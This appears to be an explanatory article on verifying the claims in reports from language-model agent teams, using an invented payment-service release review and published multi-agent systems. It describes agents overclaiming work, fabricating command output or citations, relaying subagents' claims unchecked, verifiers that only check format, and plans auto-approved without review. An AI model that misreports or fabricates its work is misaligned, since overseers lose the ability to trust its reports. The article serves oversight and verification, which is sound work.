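# Verifying the claims of language model agent teams that keep shared records

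## What does it mean to verify a claim made by a team of agents?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works through a task by taking actions and using the results. Developers now run several agents together on one job, with a shared task list and a way to exchange messages. At the end, a person who usually hasn't watched the work receives a written report. Verifying the report means checking whether its statements are true, using what the agents left behind and any other evidence that can be inspected.

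### Agents, transcripts and teams

A language model alone only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a second program, the harness, which gives it tools for tasks such as reading files, searching the web and running code. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request based on that result. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Eventually the model stops calling tools and writes a final message.

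At any moment, a model can take into account only what is in its context window, which includes the conversation so far, file contents, command output and instructions. The window has limited space, so as it fills, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detail from early in the work. The harness also writes each message, tool call and result to a separate file, the transcript, as the work goes on. The model writes its final message from the context window. If a summary has replaced the output of a test run from three hours ago, what the message says about that run is based on the summary, but the transcript should still contain the output.

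An agent can also hand work to another agent. In one-shot delegation, it sends a written brief to a helper, called a subagent, and gets back a single report. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code subagents normally start with a fresh context window, so they do not see the main agent's conversation or the files it has already read. Their tool calls stay out of the main agent's context, so the main agent receives their answer without the work that produced it.

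An agent team is a group of agents that persist through a piece of work, message one another and share records. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one such arrangement, an experimental feature that is off by default. One agent, the lead, creates the tasks, assigns them and combines the results. The other members, called teammates, each have their own context window, can claim tasks for themselves and can message any other member by name. The shared records include a task list, which gives each task's owner, status and dependencies, and a log of the members' messages. The members may also share files. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), teams differ from one-shot delegation mainly in persistence, because a subagent ends once it has returned its result, whereas a teammate stays for many assignments and becomes familiar with its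 part of the job. This distinction is not always sharp in actual products. Claude Code, for instance, can resume a finished subagent and send it a further question.

A teammate receives the lead's instructions but not the lead's conversation. The lead receives the teammates' messages and final answers but does not automatically see everything they read. So it is possible that no member has seen all of the work when the lead describes it.

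### A release review

An invented case will make the rest concrete. A company keeps the code of its payment service in a repository (a project folder together with its history of changes) of 100 files. Before a new version goes out to customers, the release manager asks an agent team to review the code. The team consists of a lead and three teammates. Two of the teammates, the readers, take 50 files each. The third, the tester, runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code behaves as its developers intended. Before starting, the tester drafts a plan for the review and sends it to the lead for approval. Some hours later the release manager receives a report with four statements:

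- The team read all 100 files.
- The test suite passed.
- The service writes no secrets to its logs.
- The lead approved the plan.

"Secrets" are passwords, access keys and similar credentials. The "logs" in the third statement are the files where the running service records its activity. These files are separate from the team's message log.

The four sentences look alike, but they make different kinds of claims. The claim that the team read the files is an action claim, which is about what agents did. The claim that the test suite passed is an event claim, which is about something that happened at a particular time with a particular result. The claim that the service writes no secrets to its logs is a world claim, which is about how a thing is, whatever the team did. The claim that the lead approved the plan is an authority claim, which is about whether someone with the power to permit a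 thing permitted it. Many sentences in real reports mix these kinds. For example, "We checked the logging code and it is safe" contains an action claim and a world claim, and either could be false while the other is true.

### What would settle each statement

The release manager can check the action claim against the teammates' transcripts. She, or a script she runs, lists the 100 files in the version due for release, collects every file-reading call and its result, and compares the two lists. If 40 files never appear in those calls, and no other tool call returned their contents, the statement is an overclaim, meaning a report of work that the transcripts show the agents did not do.

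Counting file names can mislead because an agent may read only part of a file. The file-reading tool from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets the model choose the starting line and the number of lines to return. LangChain's instructions to the model suggest reading 100 lines first and removing the limit only when an edit requires the whole file. Since a reviewer makes no edits, a 900-line file could appear in the transcript as a successful read even though the tool never returned 800 of its lines. The comparison therefore has to cover line ranges as well as file names. Even full coverage establishes only that the text entered a context window, not that the model noticed a flaw in it.

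The event claim needs evidence of the test run: the command, the version of the code, how many tests ran, passed and were left out, and the test program's result code. The tester's transcript should contain most of this. The records of an automated build server might too, and they have the advantage that no agent wrote them. An action claim about testing would be easier to satisfy, since the tester could truthfully report that it ran the tests even if half of them failed. A real run on record may still not support the event claim. The tester may have run the tests for only one folder or told the test program to skip the ones that kept failing, or one of the readers may have changed a file afterwards. The release manager can also run the suite again. This would be a new event and would not establish what happened earlier in the day, but she cares mainly about the code as it will ship, so a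 fresh run on the final version may be more useful to her than proof of the old one.

Records of the work are not enough to verify the world claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may tell the user that it has made the booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The secrets statement is harder to check, because a query can find a reservation, while "no secrets" covers every path the code can take. Someone could go through each logging instruction in the code and work out which values can reach it, or run the service with a made-up password and then search the logs for that password. One hit would refute the claim, but clean searches would only raise confidence in it, because an outside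 library may keep logs of its own and a rare error may print far more than usual.

An authority claim depends on evidence from the party that gave the approval. The release manager would want the lead's approval message, a way to tell which version of the plan it covered, and a rule that gives the lead the power to approve such plans. The message alone may not be enough. In Claude Code, teammates that join while the lead is in a planning mode must submit a plan before they change anything. Anthropic explains that the lead never reviews this plan, because the software running the lead's session approves every such request automatically. The records would then contain a genuine approval of a plan that nobody had considered. Whether the statement in the report is true depends on what "approved" means, and the release manager would most likely take it to mean that a person or an agent had read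 the plan.

Verifying an approval also means checking who gave it. Under Claude Code's rules, a teammate cannot answer a permission prompt or consent on the user's behalf. When the user has put a classifier (a second model that screens actions) in charge of permissions, the classifier treats approvals relayed from one agent to another as untrusted. Anthropic applies the same principle to subagents, whose reports reach the main agent under a header stating that any approval claims inside carry no authority from the user. Suppose the tester's plan included running the tests against the live customer database. Even if the lead read the whole plan carefully and approved it, the tester would still lack the release manager's permission.

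### Traceable, supported, verified and true

We can know what evidence would settle a statement without knowing how far anyone has got in settling it. Four words describe the stages, but people don't clearly distinguish those words in ordinary conversation.

A claim is *traceable* if a reader can find in the records who made it and what source its author gave. It is *supported* if the cited evidence bears it out. It is *verified* if someone or something other than its author has checked it against evidence, confirmed it, and recorded the check. It is *true* if it matches the facts. A claim can meet any of the first three definitions without meeting the next.

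The release manager traces the secrets statement through the message log to the second reader, which cited the file that configures logging. She opens the file and finds a setting that writes every incoming request to the logs in full, including the access token that identifies the customer. The claim is traceable, but its source contradicts it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, classes a citation that an agent supplies itself as a declared link, and rates declared links the weakest kind because the cited source need not support the claim. The survey also separates support from influence, because a tool result can change what an agent decides without justifying the decision. The second reader may well have opened the configuration file and written its sentence as a result. Even a transcript showing both steps would not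 establish that the file supports the sentence. To determine that, someone has to read the two together and judge whether they fit.

The test statement shows how a claim can be supported without being verified. The tester cites a saved output file, which lists 412 tests that all ran and passed on the release version. The file supports the claim even if nobody opens it, but verification requires someone to check. The lead did not verify the claim by copying the sentence into its report, and if both readers had repeated it in their messages, the log would contain three copies of a claim that came from one agent. Wang and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean whether evidence supports a claim or an action. The stricter definition adds a separate checker and a record for the benefit of someone who was not there. An author that rereads its own work may repeat its own misreading, and without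 a record, that person would have to trust that the check took place.

The checker can be a program. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code defines a verification loop as a check, such as a test suite or a build, that the agent can run and must pass before it stops. Without one, the agent alone decides whether the work is finished. A second agent can also do the checking if it has something definite to check for. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that a verifier told only to judge whether the output is good will approve it, and Anthropic regards this as the most common way teams fail with that design. In the release review, a list of every logging instruction, with the values each one prints, would be a real check of the second reader's finding, while a message from the first reader that it "looks right" would not.

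A claim can pass a real check and still be false. Suppose the first reader searches all 100 files for logging instructions that mention a password, a key or a token, finds none, and records the search and its result in the task list. A different agent has checked the claim against evidence and left a record, so the claim counts as verified. But an error handler in file 73 prints the service's entire configuration, including the database password, on a line that contains none of the search words, so the service does write a secret to its logs. Calling a claim "verified" is therefore incomplete without saying what the check consisted of.

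A claim can also be true but impossible to trace to evidence. If the tests passed but nobody kept the output and the tester's transcript is gone, the statement in the report is true, but the release manager cannot trace it to anything. She has no reason to believe that the tests passed, though she would be wrong to conclude that they failed.

### The reader who cannot repeat the work

The release manager could ignore most of these distinctions if she had time to read 100 files herself, but she asked for a team because she doesn't. The findings she receives have been summarized twice, first by each teammate for the lead and then by the lead for her, and a statement can lose its qualifications at either step. "I found no secrets in the files I searched" easily becomes "the service writes no secrets to its logs", which turns a narrow action claim into a broad world claim.

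With only the finished report, she can accept it, reject it or start the review again. Once she knows what kind of claim each statement is and how far anyone has checked it, she can divide her hour among them. She can rerun the test suite in a few minutes. A script can compare the file list with the transcripts, and if three files were not read, she can read them. To check the approval, she needs to find one message and then judge whether the plan contained anything that required her own consent, which no agent can decide for her. She should probably spend most of the hour on the secrets statement, because a mistake there would expose customers and the team's records, even if complete, can establish the least about it. The second reader cited a file, so she at least knows which one to open first.

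## What can be checked when a subagent returns only a report?

The release manager could have used one-shot delegation instead of a team. Anthropic recommends starting with it for most multi-agent work because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. One of its examples is an automated code review with separate subagents for security, test coverage, style and architecture. The release manager would then receive one summary of several reports, with no shared task list or messages between reviewers to consult. Her checks would depend on the reports' contents and any outside evidence.

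### From the brief to the answer

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering questions that take many web searches. As in Claude Code, each subagent starts with a fresh context window and learns about the main agent's work only from the brief. It uses the same model as the main agent, and it searches, opens pages and reasons until it writes a report. In the paper's notation, the subagent's sequence begins with the brief *b* and ends with the report *r*, and the main agent observes only *r*, as the result of a single tool call. The main agent then writes the user's answer from the reports and anything it has looked up itself.

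The SearchSwarm project page reproduces one session, including steps that the main agent could not see. The user asked which Australian motorway fits a set of clues, including that its first northern section opened in late 2025, that planners first gave it another name, and that it cost just over 1.5 billion dollars. The main agent ran three subagents in parallel, and all three named the Coomera Connector, a partly built motorway in Queensland. After a second round with two more subagents, the main agent gave that answer, which was correct, but information was lost at every step.

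The brief to the first subagent left out some clues, including the one about equal funding from the federal and state governments. The subagent found totals of 1.53, 2.1 and 3.4 billion dollars in different sources and spent several steps trying to determine which one the question meant. The missing clue might have helped it choose. Lan and colleagues had noticed that subagents given only a simple instruction tend to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent has already confirmed. They therefore tell the main agent to explain why the task matters, what it has established, what remains uncertain and which leads it has ruled out.

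The first subagent took 19 steps and another took 55, but the main agent saw none of them, including one where a government page at first returned a security check instead of its contents. The main agent also could not see why a subagent stopped. In this system, a subagent that exceeds its limit of 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) is made to answer immediately by the software. A report written because the subagent ran out of space may look just like one written because it had finished searching.

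The first subagent compared the Coomera Connector with four other roads and reported "no evidence of a former corridor name" for two of them. The session shows searches for the Coomera Connector's earlier name but none for either of those two roads', so the subagent had probably found no evidence because it had hardly looked. In its answer to the user, the main agent shortened the remark to "no former corridor name", which turned a statement about what the subagent had found into a claim about the roads themselves.

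Anthropic warns that critical details are often lost after several handoffs through a main agent. Source links, qualifiers and open questions are lost first, according to *Sequential subagents*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin. These are also the parts of a report that a checker needs most.

### SearchSwarm's citation rule

The main agent cannot watch the subagent work, so it has to judge the report by its contents. Lan and colleagues argue that without sources it cannot tell a well-supported conclusion from a misreading or something the subagent made up. A subagent that read twenty pages and one that answered from memory could write the same sentence. A citation lets the main agent check that sentence against a source outside the report.

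Their instructions to subagents therefore require an inline citation for every important conclusion, including every named entity, date, place and factual claim. The cited page must state the claim or directly entail it. A page on the same topic does not qualify, and the instructions call an invalid citation "strictly worse than none". If the subagent cannot support a claim from text it has retrieved, it must drop the claim or point out the gap. It must also mark any source that it has seen only in a search result and has not opened. The main agent cites sources in its final answer under similar rules, so that the user can go from the answer to the cited pages.

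Lan and colleagues did not test this rule separately. They gave another model, DeepSeek V3.2, 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. With an existing research framework and no subagents, it scored 47.7. Adding the delegation tool with a bare description raised the score to 50.0, and the full set of instructions raised it to 57.7. But those instructions also encourage delegation and call for thorough briefs, and no version removed only the citations. The scores also measure only whether the final answers were correct, not whether the cited pages supported the claims.

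The trained model's behaviour offers some indirect evidence that the main agent uses the citations. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 26.4% of the main agent's tool calls opened web pages and 11.1% were searches. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to the main agent's tendency to follow links from subagents' reports. They do not report what share of the citations it opened or how often a cited page failed to support the claim. They removed training examples that cited nonexistent sources, which suggests that the instructions alone had not prevented such citations.

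### A false sentence with a citation

In the motorway session, an error got through under this rule. The final answer gave August 2025 as the date the name "Coomera Connector" became public, and cited a news article. But according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Coomera Connector* history page, the corridor formally received that name on 15 March 2019.

The first subagent had opened the department's page, and its report gave the 2019 date with a citation. The next sentence of the report gave the August 2025 date and cited an article that the subagent had seen only as a search result. The article may instead have been about the road's number, M9, which the subagent mentioned in the same sentence. The main agent kept only the August 2025 date.

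The main agent had enough information to notice the problem. The two dates were side by side in the report, and the label on the second source showed that the subagent had not opened it. The final answer even quotes a 2021 parliamentary reply that uses the supposedly new name. The main agent did question other parts of the reports. It noticed that the consortium building the motorway was not the one that had built the railway in the clues, and it sent out the second round of subagents to check that and the funding. The date did not affect which motorway was the answer, so it probably got less attention. For the same reason, a benchmark would mark the whole response as correct.

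The citation was still useful because a reader who cares about the date can use it to find the problem in a few minutes. The reader would otherwise have had no place to start checking a claim stated with confidence.

### Do main agents check what they relay?

A main agent can catch such errors only if it checks for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an experiment in which the company asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. According to its review, internal accounts and some early measurements indicated that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without checking them.

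Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to include multi-agent and subagent settings in future assessments. The review gives no rate and does not describe the measurements, so it is evidence that the behaviour occurs but not that it is common, or more common in Opus 5 than in other models. Much like a main agent, an outside reader has a model's report about internal discussions they cannot read. Anthropic's staff can read them, which is a reason to give the statement some weight.

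A subagent may invent what it reports. Anthropic found some instances in Opus 5's training transcripts in which the model fabricated command output, file contents or citations for work it had not done. A main agent that relays reports without checking them would relay such fabrications too.

### The checks that remain

The easiest check is to open the citations. In SearchSwarm, however, the page-opening tool returns a summary of the page written for a particular goal, so the main agent is comparing a subagent's claim with another piece of generated text. A person who opens the link can read the page itself.

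If the subagent has produced an artifact, someone can inspect it rather than rely on the report. Suppose a subagent says it stopped the payment service from logging access tokens. The release manager can compare the old and new versions of the file, then send a made-up token through the service and search the logs for it. This works even if the report is poor, but it can't verify a claim about effort, such as "I read all 50 files", because reading leaves no trace in the artifact.

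Someone checking the report can also have the work done again. Rerunning a test suite gives a definite result, but rerunning a research task gives another report, which may well repeat the same mistake if the same model searches the web again with the same brief. The second round in the motorway session was better designed. One new brief asked whether Fulton Hogan had led the railway consortium, and the subagent answered with a citation to the company's own project page. A narrow question like this gives the main agent one fact to compare with one page, though the agent still has to open the page.

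Checking claims about what the subagent did requires its stored session. One-shot delegation can leave a full record, as the motorway session shows, and anyone who reads that record can see which searches the subagent never made. But SearchSwarm gives its main agent no tool for opening the record, so the agent that writes the answer may be unable to make a check that the person running the system can. Records also expire. Claude Code users can set how long the program keeps session transcripts, and someone who questions a report after that period may find that the transcript is gone.

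Some products, such as Claude Code, can resume a finished subagent, which makes it possible to ask follow-up questions about its report. A question may well produce a missing link or file name, but the answer comes from the agent that made the original claim, so someone else still has to check it. In Claude Code, subagents that the main agent has named can also message one another. If the user has enabled agent teams in an interactive session, a subagent that the main agent names normally starts as a teammate, even if nobody asked for a team.

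### Writing a brief for a checkable report

How much work these checks take depends largely on the brief. UT Austin contrasts two briefs for the same research. The vague one reads, "Research subagents and tell me what matters. Be thorough." The bounded one asks for measured costs of agent teams from official Anthropic sources, in at most five claims, each with its web address and the exact supporting passage. It also rules out a product survey and tells the subagent to stop after three sources.

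The vague brief could produce three pages of sensible prose with claims that are hard even to count. With the bounded brief, the main agent can check all five claims. A program can test whether each passage appears at its address, which would expose an invented quotation without any judgment about its meaning. An agent or a person then has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, and may need to read the paragraphs around it. The subagent needs a tool that returns the page's text, since it can't reliably copy an exact passage from a summary.

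Teaching slides from UT Austin treat a brief as a contract with four fields: the objective, the output, the permitted tools and the boundaries, which include a rule for when to stop. They also recommend that the subagent return a short receipt that a program can read. The sample receipt lists the status, the claim, the files and line numbers that support it, the commands run, any open questions, and the location of the full analysis. The main agent can reject a receipt with no evidence without reading further. The list of commands is still the subagent's own statement, and only the transcript can confirm it. The slides report no experiment on whether such briefs lead to fewer false claims.

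A limit of five claims would also work badly for some tasks. The release manager wants to know that the service writes *no* secrets to its logs, and no single passage can support that. Her brief should ask for every logging instruction in the code, with its file, line number and printed values, along with the search terms the subagent used and any files it did not open. She can then compare the list with her own search. If the subagent lists 60 logging instructions and a plain text search finds 74, she knows the review is incomplete without judging any of the entries.

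## What do shared task lists, message logs and persistent teams make checkable?

A transcript records one agent's work, but a team also leaves records of what happened between agents, such as who took which task, who told whom what, and whether anyone disagreed. When the release manager reads that the service writes no secrets to its logs, she can use those records to find the agent that first made the claim, and she may still be able to question it.

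### How a Claude Code team keeps track of its work

According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, each task on the shared list is pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on other tasks, and no teammate can claim it until those are completed. In the release review, the lead might create a task for each reader, one for the test run and a final task for combining the findings, which depends on all the others. Once the readers and the tester have marked their tasks completed, the software unblocks the final task.

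A teammate that picks its own tasks takes the next unassigned, unblocked one. If two teammates try to take the same task at once, a file lock lets only one succeed, so they don't both do the same work.

Each agent has its own mailbox file, and the software reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's file. Each message goes to one named recipient, so a teammate has to send three messages to tell three others something. When a teammate finishes and stops, the software sends the lead an idle notice that includes the teammate's final answer. If the teammate stopped because a request to the model failed, the notice reports the failure and includes the error text. In one-shot delegation, Claude Code similarly marks a subagent's report as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit, according to Anthropic.

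Some teams have no task list. According to Anthropic, Claude Code provides the task tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. On a newer model such as Opus 5, someone has to turn them on, and agents without them coordinate through messages alone. The release manager should check this before the review starts, because turning the tools on afterwards won't produce a list of what the team had planned.

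The mailboxes are also less permanent than the task list, because Claude Code removes their directory when the session ends. A later reader would have to recover the messages from the transcripts, where each one should appear as a tool call by its sender.

### Two other designs

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), the Apodex Team's report on its model and agent software, describes a task board that ties tasks more closely to results. The lead writes its plan to the board before it delegates any work, and each item has a description, owners and dependencies. An item can also link to the evidence or files that subagents returned. On such a board, the item for the secrets check could link to the second reader's list of logging instructions, and the release manager could open it directly. Anthropic's guide to agent teams mentions no such link, so in Claude Code she would probably have to look for the list in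 the second reader's transcript.

The board is stored outside the model's context window. The software regularly copies its current version back into the lead's conversation, so the lead can still see the plan after the software has summarized older messages. But the board exists only in a running process. If that process restarts, the software cannot restore the board, although a user's program may have kept the last copy it received.

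Apodex also records a subagent's progress separately from the status of its item, whereas a status of "completed" can confuse the two. The software records whether the subagent is queued, is running or has reported. The lead marks the item as open, in progress, resolved or cancelled, and should choose "resolved" only when it has the result and someone has checked it sufficiently. An item can therefore stay open after a subagent has reported on it, perhaps because the report contradicts another one. In Claude Code, a completed task may mean only that its owner has stopped working on it.

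The software won't accept a normal final answer until the lead has resolved or cancelled every active item. If the lead started in planning mode, it must also have run at least one subagent and used an independent verifier. These rules do more to prevent items from being left open than to check the report's claims, because the lead decides what counts as resolved, links to evidence are optional, and the lead could satisfy the verifier rule by having just one of fifty claims checked. The Apodex Team acknowledges that none of these mechanisms guarantees a correct source, computation or conclusion.

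The software checks claims about delivered files more strictly. An agent must list files before publishing them, and the software compares each one with an earlier snapshot so that an empty file or an old file of the same name does not pass as new work. It also looks for files that the agent claims to deliver in its final answer but did not list. A program can settle these claims because it can check directly whether a file exists.

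*Agent Team Work Zone* (Shouren Wang, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code, where resuming a session brings back the lead agent but not its teammates. The add-on gives each teammate a folder inside the project, with files for its role, current work, finished work and commitments. Each teammate also writes checkpoints that list its objective, decisions, open questions and important files. If a teammate is about to go idle and its last checkpoint is at least 15 minutes old, the add-on keeps it active and reminds it to write another. After a restart, one command starts a new set of teammates, and each reads its predecessor's files.

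In this add-on, messages are also files, with a sender, a recipient and a status that moves from open to in progress to resolved. Only the sender may archive a message. An earlier version let recipients do it, so a message could go into the archive before its sender saw the result. The software never deletes anything from the archive, so a reader can still find an exchange long after the team has gone. Wang presents the work as a design manual and reports no benchmarks or user studies, so there is little evidence of how well rebuilt teams perform.

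Common records are much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a speech-recognition program called Hearsay-II, in which separate modules for sounds, words and grammar read and wrote hypotheses in one shared data structure, the blackboard. The program linked a proposed word to the sounds that supported it, so the blackboard contained reasons as well as conclusions. Later programs of this type became known as blackboard systems. Anthropic describes a similar pattern for language model agents, called "shared state", in which agents read and write a common store directly, without a lead agent passing information between them.

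### Who owned which task

The task list is the quickest way to find out who was responsible for a piece of work. If the release manager doubts the claim about secrets, she can look up which teammate owned that check and read its transcript, instead of searching the whole team's.

Dependencies show her the order in which the lead meant the work to happen. If the task of combining the findings did not depend on the test run, the lead could have written its report before the tests finished, and she should compare the times in the transcripts to check. Dependencies also show which later tasks may have relied on a faulty result, such as a test run on an old version of the code. Apodex's lead uses its board this way during the work, so that a false premise affects only the items that depend on it.

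The list can also reveal work that nobody did. Suppose the lead created a task to check what the service's error handlers print, but the task is still pending with no owner, and the final report doesn't mention it. The release manager knows from the list that the lead considered this check worth doing and that no teammate took it on. With one-shot delegation, the main agent's transcript might mention error handlers in passing, but she would have to know to look for that.

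How much someone can learn from the task list depends on how finely the lead divided the work. A task called "review files 1 to 50" has a single status for all 50 files. If the agent reviewing them stopped after 30 and marked the task complete, the list would not show that 20 files were missed. If the work had been split into five tasks of ten files each, two would probably still be pending. Anthropic suggests five or six tasks per teammate, each with a clear deliverable, to keep teammates productive and make work easier to reassign. Smaller tasks also make the list more informative to someone checking it.

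A list with no unfinished tasks doesn't prove that the team did all the work. Anthropic explains that an agent can delete a task it no longer needs, so the task about error handlers could disappear from the list. The deletion is a tool call and should remain in the transcript of the agent that made it. On Apodex's board, an abandoned item can have the status "cancelled", which gives a reader a reason to ask why. A list can also show finished work as unfinished, because teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed.

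### Who told whom, and who objected

Suppose a test deliberately triggers an error, and the tester notices the database password in the output. It messages the lead that the error handler in file 73 printed a password, but the lead still reports that the service writes no secrets to its logs. A release manager who has only the report would have no reason to suspect a disagreement. If she also has the message log, she can search for "password", find the tester's objection and see whether the lead replied.

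The objection is useful to her even if the tester was mistaken, because it gives her one file to open. It may also make her trust the rest of the report less, since a lead that received a specific warning and left it out may have left out others.

If the log contains no objections, she first has to find out who saw the claim. The second reader may have sent its conclusion only to the lead. The first reader and the tester would then have had no chance to disagree, so their silence would not be evidence that the claim is true. Even a teammate that received the claim may have been busy with another task and had no reason to examine it.

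She also can't assume that a sent message was delivered. If the user has put a classifier in charge of permissions, it reviews messages between agents and can block one before delivery. The tester's transcript could then contain a warning that the lead never received. To establish that the lead knew about the password, she needs to find the message in the lead's transcript too.

The log can also show where a claim came from and how its wording changed. If both readers told the lead that the logging code was safe, the messages may show that the first reader was only repeating the second. After one-shot delegation, she could compare a subagent's report with the main agent's answer, but the team's log also contains what the agents told each other before anything reached the lead.

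### Asking the teammate that made the claim

While the session lasts, the release manager can open the second reader's transcript in Claude Code and ask the second reader a question. The second reader's context window may still contain the files it read and the possibilities it rejected, most of which it left out of its final answer.

She should ask the second reader a question whose answer she can check, such as which logging instructions it left out of its list. To answer, it has to name files, and she can open them. If she only asks "Are you sure?", it can reassure her without giving her any new evidence. As with a resumed subagent, the answer doesn't verify the claim, because it comes from the agent that made the claim.

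It is better to question the second reader early, because in a long session the software may summarize its conversation, and it then answers partly from the summary. When the session ends, the teammate is gone. Anthropic warns that a resumed lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist. Wang ran into this problem and concluded that an entry in the team's files, an unread message or a status of "active" is no evidence that a teammate is still running. The add-on's rule is to send the teammate a new message and treat it as gone unless it replies.

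Agent Team Work Zone can replace a lost teammate, but the replacement knows only what the original wrote down. Suppose the second reader skipped 15 files but wrote in its checkpoint that it "reviewed the logging code". The replacement will have read that phrase and may well repeat it, without knowing that any files were skipped. Wang acknowledges this limit and calls the process reconstruction, based on summaries that deliberately leave things out. A release manager who wants to know what the second reader found would learn at least as much from reading the checkpoint as from asking the replacement.

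### A crocodile count, from planner to writer

A record from a real team shows what these questions can uncover. As a side study to a larger comparison of agent systems, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran a Claude Code agent team on the GAIA benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. The team had a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. One question asked how many nonindigenous crocodiles people had found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, and suggested getting the data from the Nonindigenous Aquatic Species database of the US Geological Survey (USGS). The published trace contains these steps:

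1. The planner ran a command that printed the first three lines of a file of questions. It sent the crocodile question to the solver.
2. The solver answered 11. As its reasoning, it wrote that according to the USGS database there were 11 confirmed occurrences. It sent the answer and the reasoning to the verifier.
3. The verifier found that 11 was a whole number in the required format, that there were no extra fields and that the reasoning was consistent. It forwarded the answer to the writer with a summary that began with the word "Verified".
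4. The writer checked whether an answer file already existed, then saved the answer in one file and the reasoning in another.

A reader can tell from this that the solver wrote the number, that the stated source was the USGS database, and that the other agents passed the number on unchanged, so the claim is traceable. The reader can also see what the verifier checked and that it raised no objection.

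No step in the trace shows an agent opening the database. The only tool calls are the planner's command, the messages, and the writer's file reads and writes. Fu and colleagues label the step in which the solver produced its answer "internal generation". The solver had instructions to rely strictly on the question and its context, and the team's general rules forbade commands that download from the network. The model may have learned the number in training or guessed it. Fu and colleagues caution that their traces show only part of what the system did, so a lookup could have gone unrecorded. But the events they retained from the case study include only three web searches, compared with 207 shell commands.

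The trace also shows no independent check of the number. The verifier was a separate agent, instructed to assess the answer's validity "as best as possible", but it received only the solver's answer and reasoning, and the trace shows no attempt to find anything else. The solver's explanation that the database gives 11 would be consistent with its answer of 11 even if the database gave a different number. To check the number, the verifier would have had to search the database for crocodiles in Florida, restrict the results to the right years and count them.

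The answer matched the one in the benchmark, so checking only the answer would have revealed nothing wrong. Another question in the same batch is more concerning. As recorded in the trace, it asked for the sum of the years of two paintings in the Smithsonian. The solver answered 23, which it said it had computed from the "associated publication years". The years of any two such paintings would add up to thousands. Fu and colleagues shortened long questions in their tables, so the original may have asked for something else, but the answer clearly doesn't fit the question as recorded. The verifier forwarded it as confirmed, and the writer saved it.

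Fu and colleagues counted such events in four team traces and found that the verifiers acted on five tasks in total and never sent an answer back for correction. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often these verifiers would catch an error. The record for the crocodile question is still useful despite the missing check. The saved files alone would give a reader a number and a reference to a respected database. With the trace, a reader can find out in a few minutes that "Verified" referred mainly to the format, and knows which database to search.

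### The release review under both arrangements

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on whether readers can check a recorded team's claims more easily than those from one-shot delegation. The table is therefore based on how the two arrangements work. It assumes that the release manager has every agent's transcript in both cases and that the team kept its task list and messages.

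On those assumptions, the team's records help least in checking the statement about the tests, because the best evidence for it is the output of the test run, which either arrangement can produce. They help more with the statement about secrets, because she can use an objection or an unclaimed task to find the right file, but she still has to inspect or test the service to find out whether the statement is true.

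| Statement in the report | One-shot delegation | Recorded team |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The team read all 100 files. | The subagents' transcripts show which files and lines the reading tool returned. | The teammates' transcripts show the same. The task list also shows who owned each group of files and whether any group went unclaimed. |
| The test suite passed. | The transcript of the subagent that ran the tests shows the command and its output. Build server records may confirm them. | The tester's transcript and the build server provide the same evidence. The task list identifies the tester, and messages may mention a file that someone changed after the run. |
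| The service writes no secrets to its logs. | The report may cite a file that she can open. No record settles the claim. | The cited file is again the place to start. The message log may contain an objection, the task list may show a check that nobody made, and she can question the claim's author while the session lasts. No record settles the claim. |
| The lead approved the plan. | The main agent's transcript shows whether a subagent returned a plan and what the main agent did next. | The message log shows who requested approval, for which plan, and what reply came back, although the software may have sent that reply automatically. |

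## Why can a full record still contain unverified claims?

Suppose the team in the release review kept every transcript, the whole task list and all the messages. In the task list, the second reader's task of checking that the service writes no secrets to its logs is marked complete. But the second reader set that status itself with a tool call, and the software stored it without checking it against the work. The release manager can learn from this entry that the second reader reported finishing, and when, but not whether it opened the files or whether the service is safe.

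Agents write most of the entries in a team's shared records, including their own statuses, messages and final answers, so these entries may be unverified. The harness, not the agents, writes the tool results in the transcripts. A record can therefore include everything the agents wrote about their work without any check of it.

### Statuses and approvals in Claude Code

Because Claude Code approves teammates' plans automatically, the record can contain a decision that nobody made. Other permission requests from teammates appear in the lead's session for the user to answer, and Anthropic calls plan approval the "designed exception". The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts, so the user may get a chance to stop a dangerous action. But if the user started the lead with the option to skip those prompts, the teammates skip them too, and the team could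 carry out an "approved" plan without anyone having read it or approved any of the commands. The software writes this approval, not the agent that wrote the plan, so even an entry from another party doesn't necessarily show that anyone checked the plan.

Anthropic also warns that when a teammate fails to mark finished work as completed, every task that depends on it stays blocked. If the tester has run the tests but left its task in progress, nobody can start combining the findings. Anthropic advises the user to check whether the work is done and then update the status by hand, or tell the lead to nudge the teammate. A user might update the status without checking, and the task list would look the same as if they had checked.

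The lead can also decide that the team has finished before all the tasks are complete. The release manager might then receive a confident report while two tasks on the list are still open. The mismatch would alert her to a problem, but she would have to read the task owners' transcripts to find out whether the lead stopped early or a teammate forgot to update the list. Anthropic gives no figures for how often any of these problems occur.

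### How often agents overstate their own work

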